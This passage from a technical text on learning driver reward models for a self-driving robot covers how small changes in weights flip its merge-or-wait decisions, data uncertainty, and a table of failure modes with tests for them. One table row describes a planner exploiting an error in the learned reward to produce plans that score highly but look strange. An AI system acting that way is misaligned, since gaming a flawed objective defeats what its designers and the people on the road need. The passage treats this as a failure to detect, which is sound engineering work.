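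θ may still need careful estimation. The researchers varied the weights only within sensible ratios, never making comfort more important than progress, for example. BIBeR also applies the progress and comfort terms only to the robot, so changing their weights tests the robot's objective, not its model of other drivers.

How much a missing term matters also depends on the rest of the model. When Huang and colleagues gave each driver her own weights, removing the courtesy feature raised the test error by only about 0.13 metres, far less than with their shared reward, presumably because the other weights could adjust to compensate. This is a prediction error, so it doesn't measure how much worse a robot would drive.

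An engineer can directly calculate how sensitive a particular decision is to the weights. With the pooled weights, the robot merges at a delay of 1 second and waits at 2 seconds. If θ_delay stays at 1.10, the decision at 1 second changes when θ_close falls from 3.30 to 2.71, and the decision at 2 seconds changes when it rises to 3.81. A change of less than 20 percent in θ_close can therefore reverse either decision, even though it would barely affect an average over a thousand routine scenes.

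The uncertainty in the data helps show whether such changes are plausible. For the 200 recorded merges, the 95 percent interval for the yielding rate is 82 to 94 percent at 1 second and 66 to 82 percent at 2 seconds. The 83 percent threshold is just inside the first interval and just above the second. More recordings would help with the 1-second decision, but the decision to wait at 2 seconds is already fairly safe, provided the merges are independent and drivers respond to the robot as they did to the recorded cars.

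### Common failures and how to find them

| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing | Predictions are right on average but wrong in some situations, such as when a car is close behind | Split the recordings by factors the model leaves out |
| The data don't determine the weights | Different weights fit equally well but lead to different plans | Plan with several of them, then collect data under conditions where they disagree |
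| The list of options is wrong | A weight has an implausible sign, or changes a lot with the candidate list | Refit with another list, excluding options people couldn't have taken |
| The model treats a systematic bias as noise | Errors repeat in the same direction, for example when a reward is far off | Refit with a shorter planning horizon or different beliefs and compare predictions on new data |
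| One θ doesn't fit everyone | The average is right, but the same people are mispredicted again and again | Hold out whole people and score each one separately |
| The weights have the wrong scale | The model ranks options correctly but is too confident or too cautious | Compare predicted and real rates, especially near the robot's decision threshold |
| The planner exploits an error in the reward | Its plans score higher than any demonstration but look strange | Have people inspect the plans, and measure reward distance on the robot's own paths |
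| People respond differently to the robot | Errors are small on recordings and large when the robot drives | Measure prediction error in closed loop |
| The planner makes poor use of predictions | Correct predictions don't improve its driving | Replace its predictions with perfect ones, then with none |
| Planning takes too long | The robot drives well only in a slowed simulation | Run every test in real time |
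| A safety rule hides a bad estimate | There are no collisions, but the rule often intervenes | Count the interventions, and switch the rule off in simulation |
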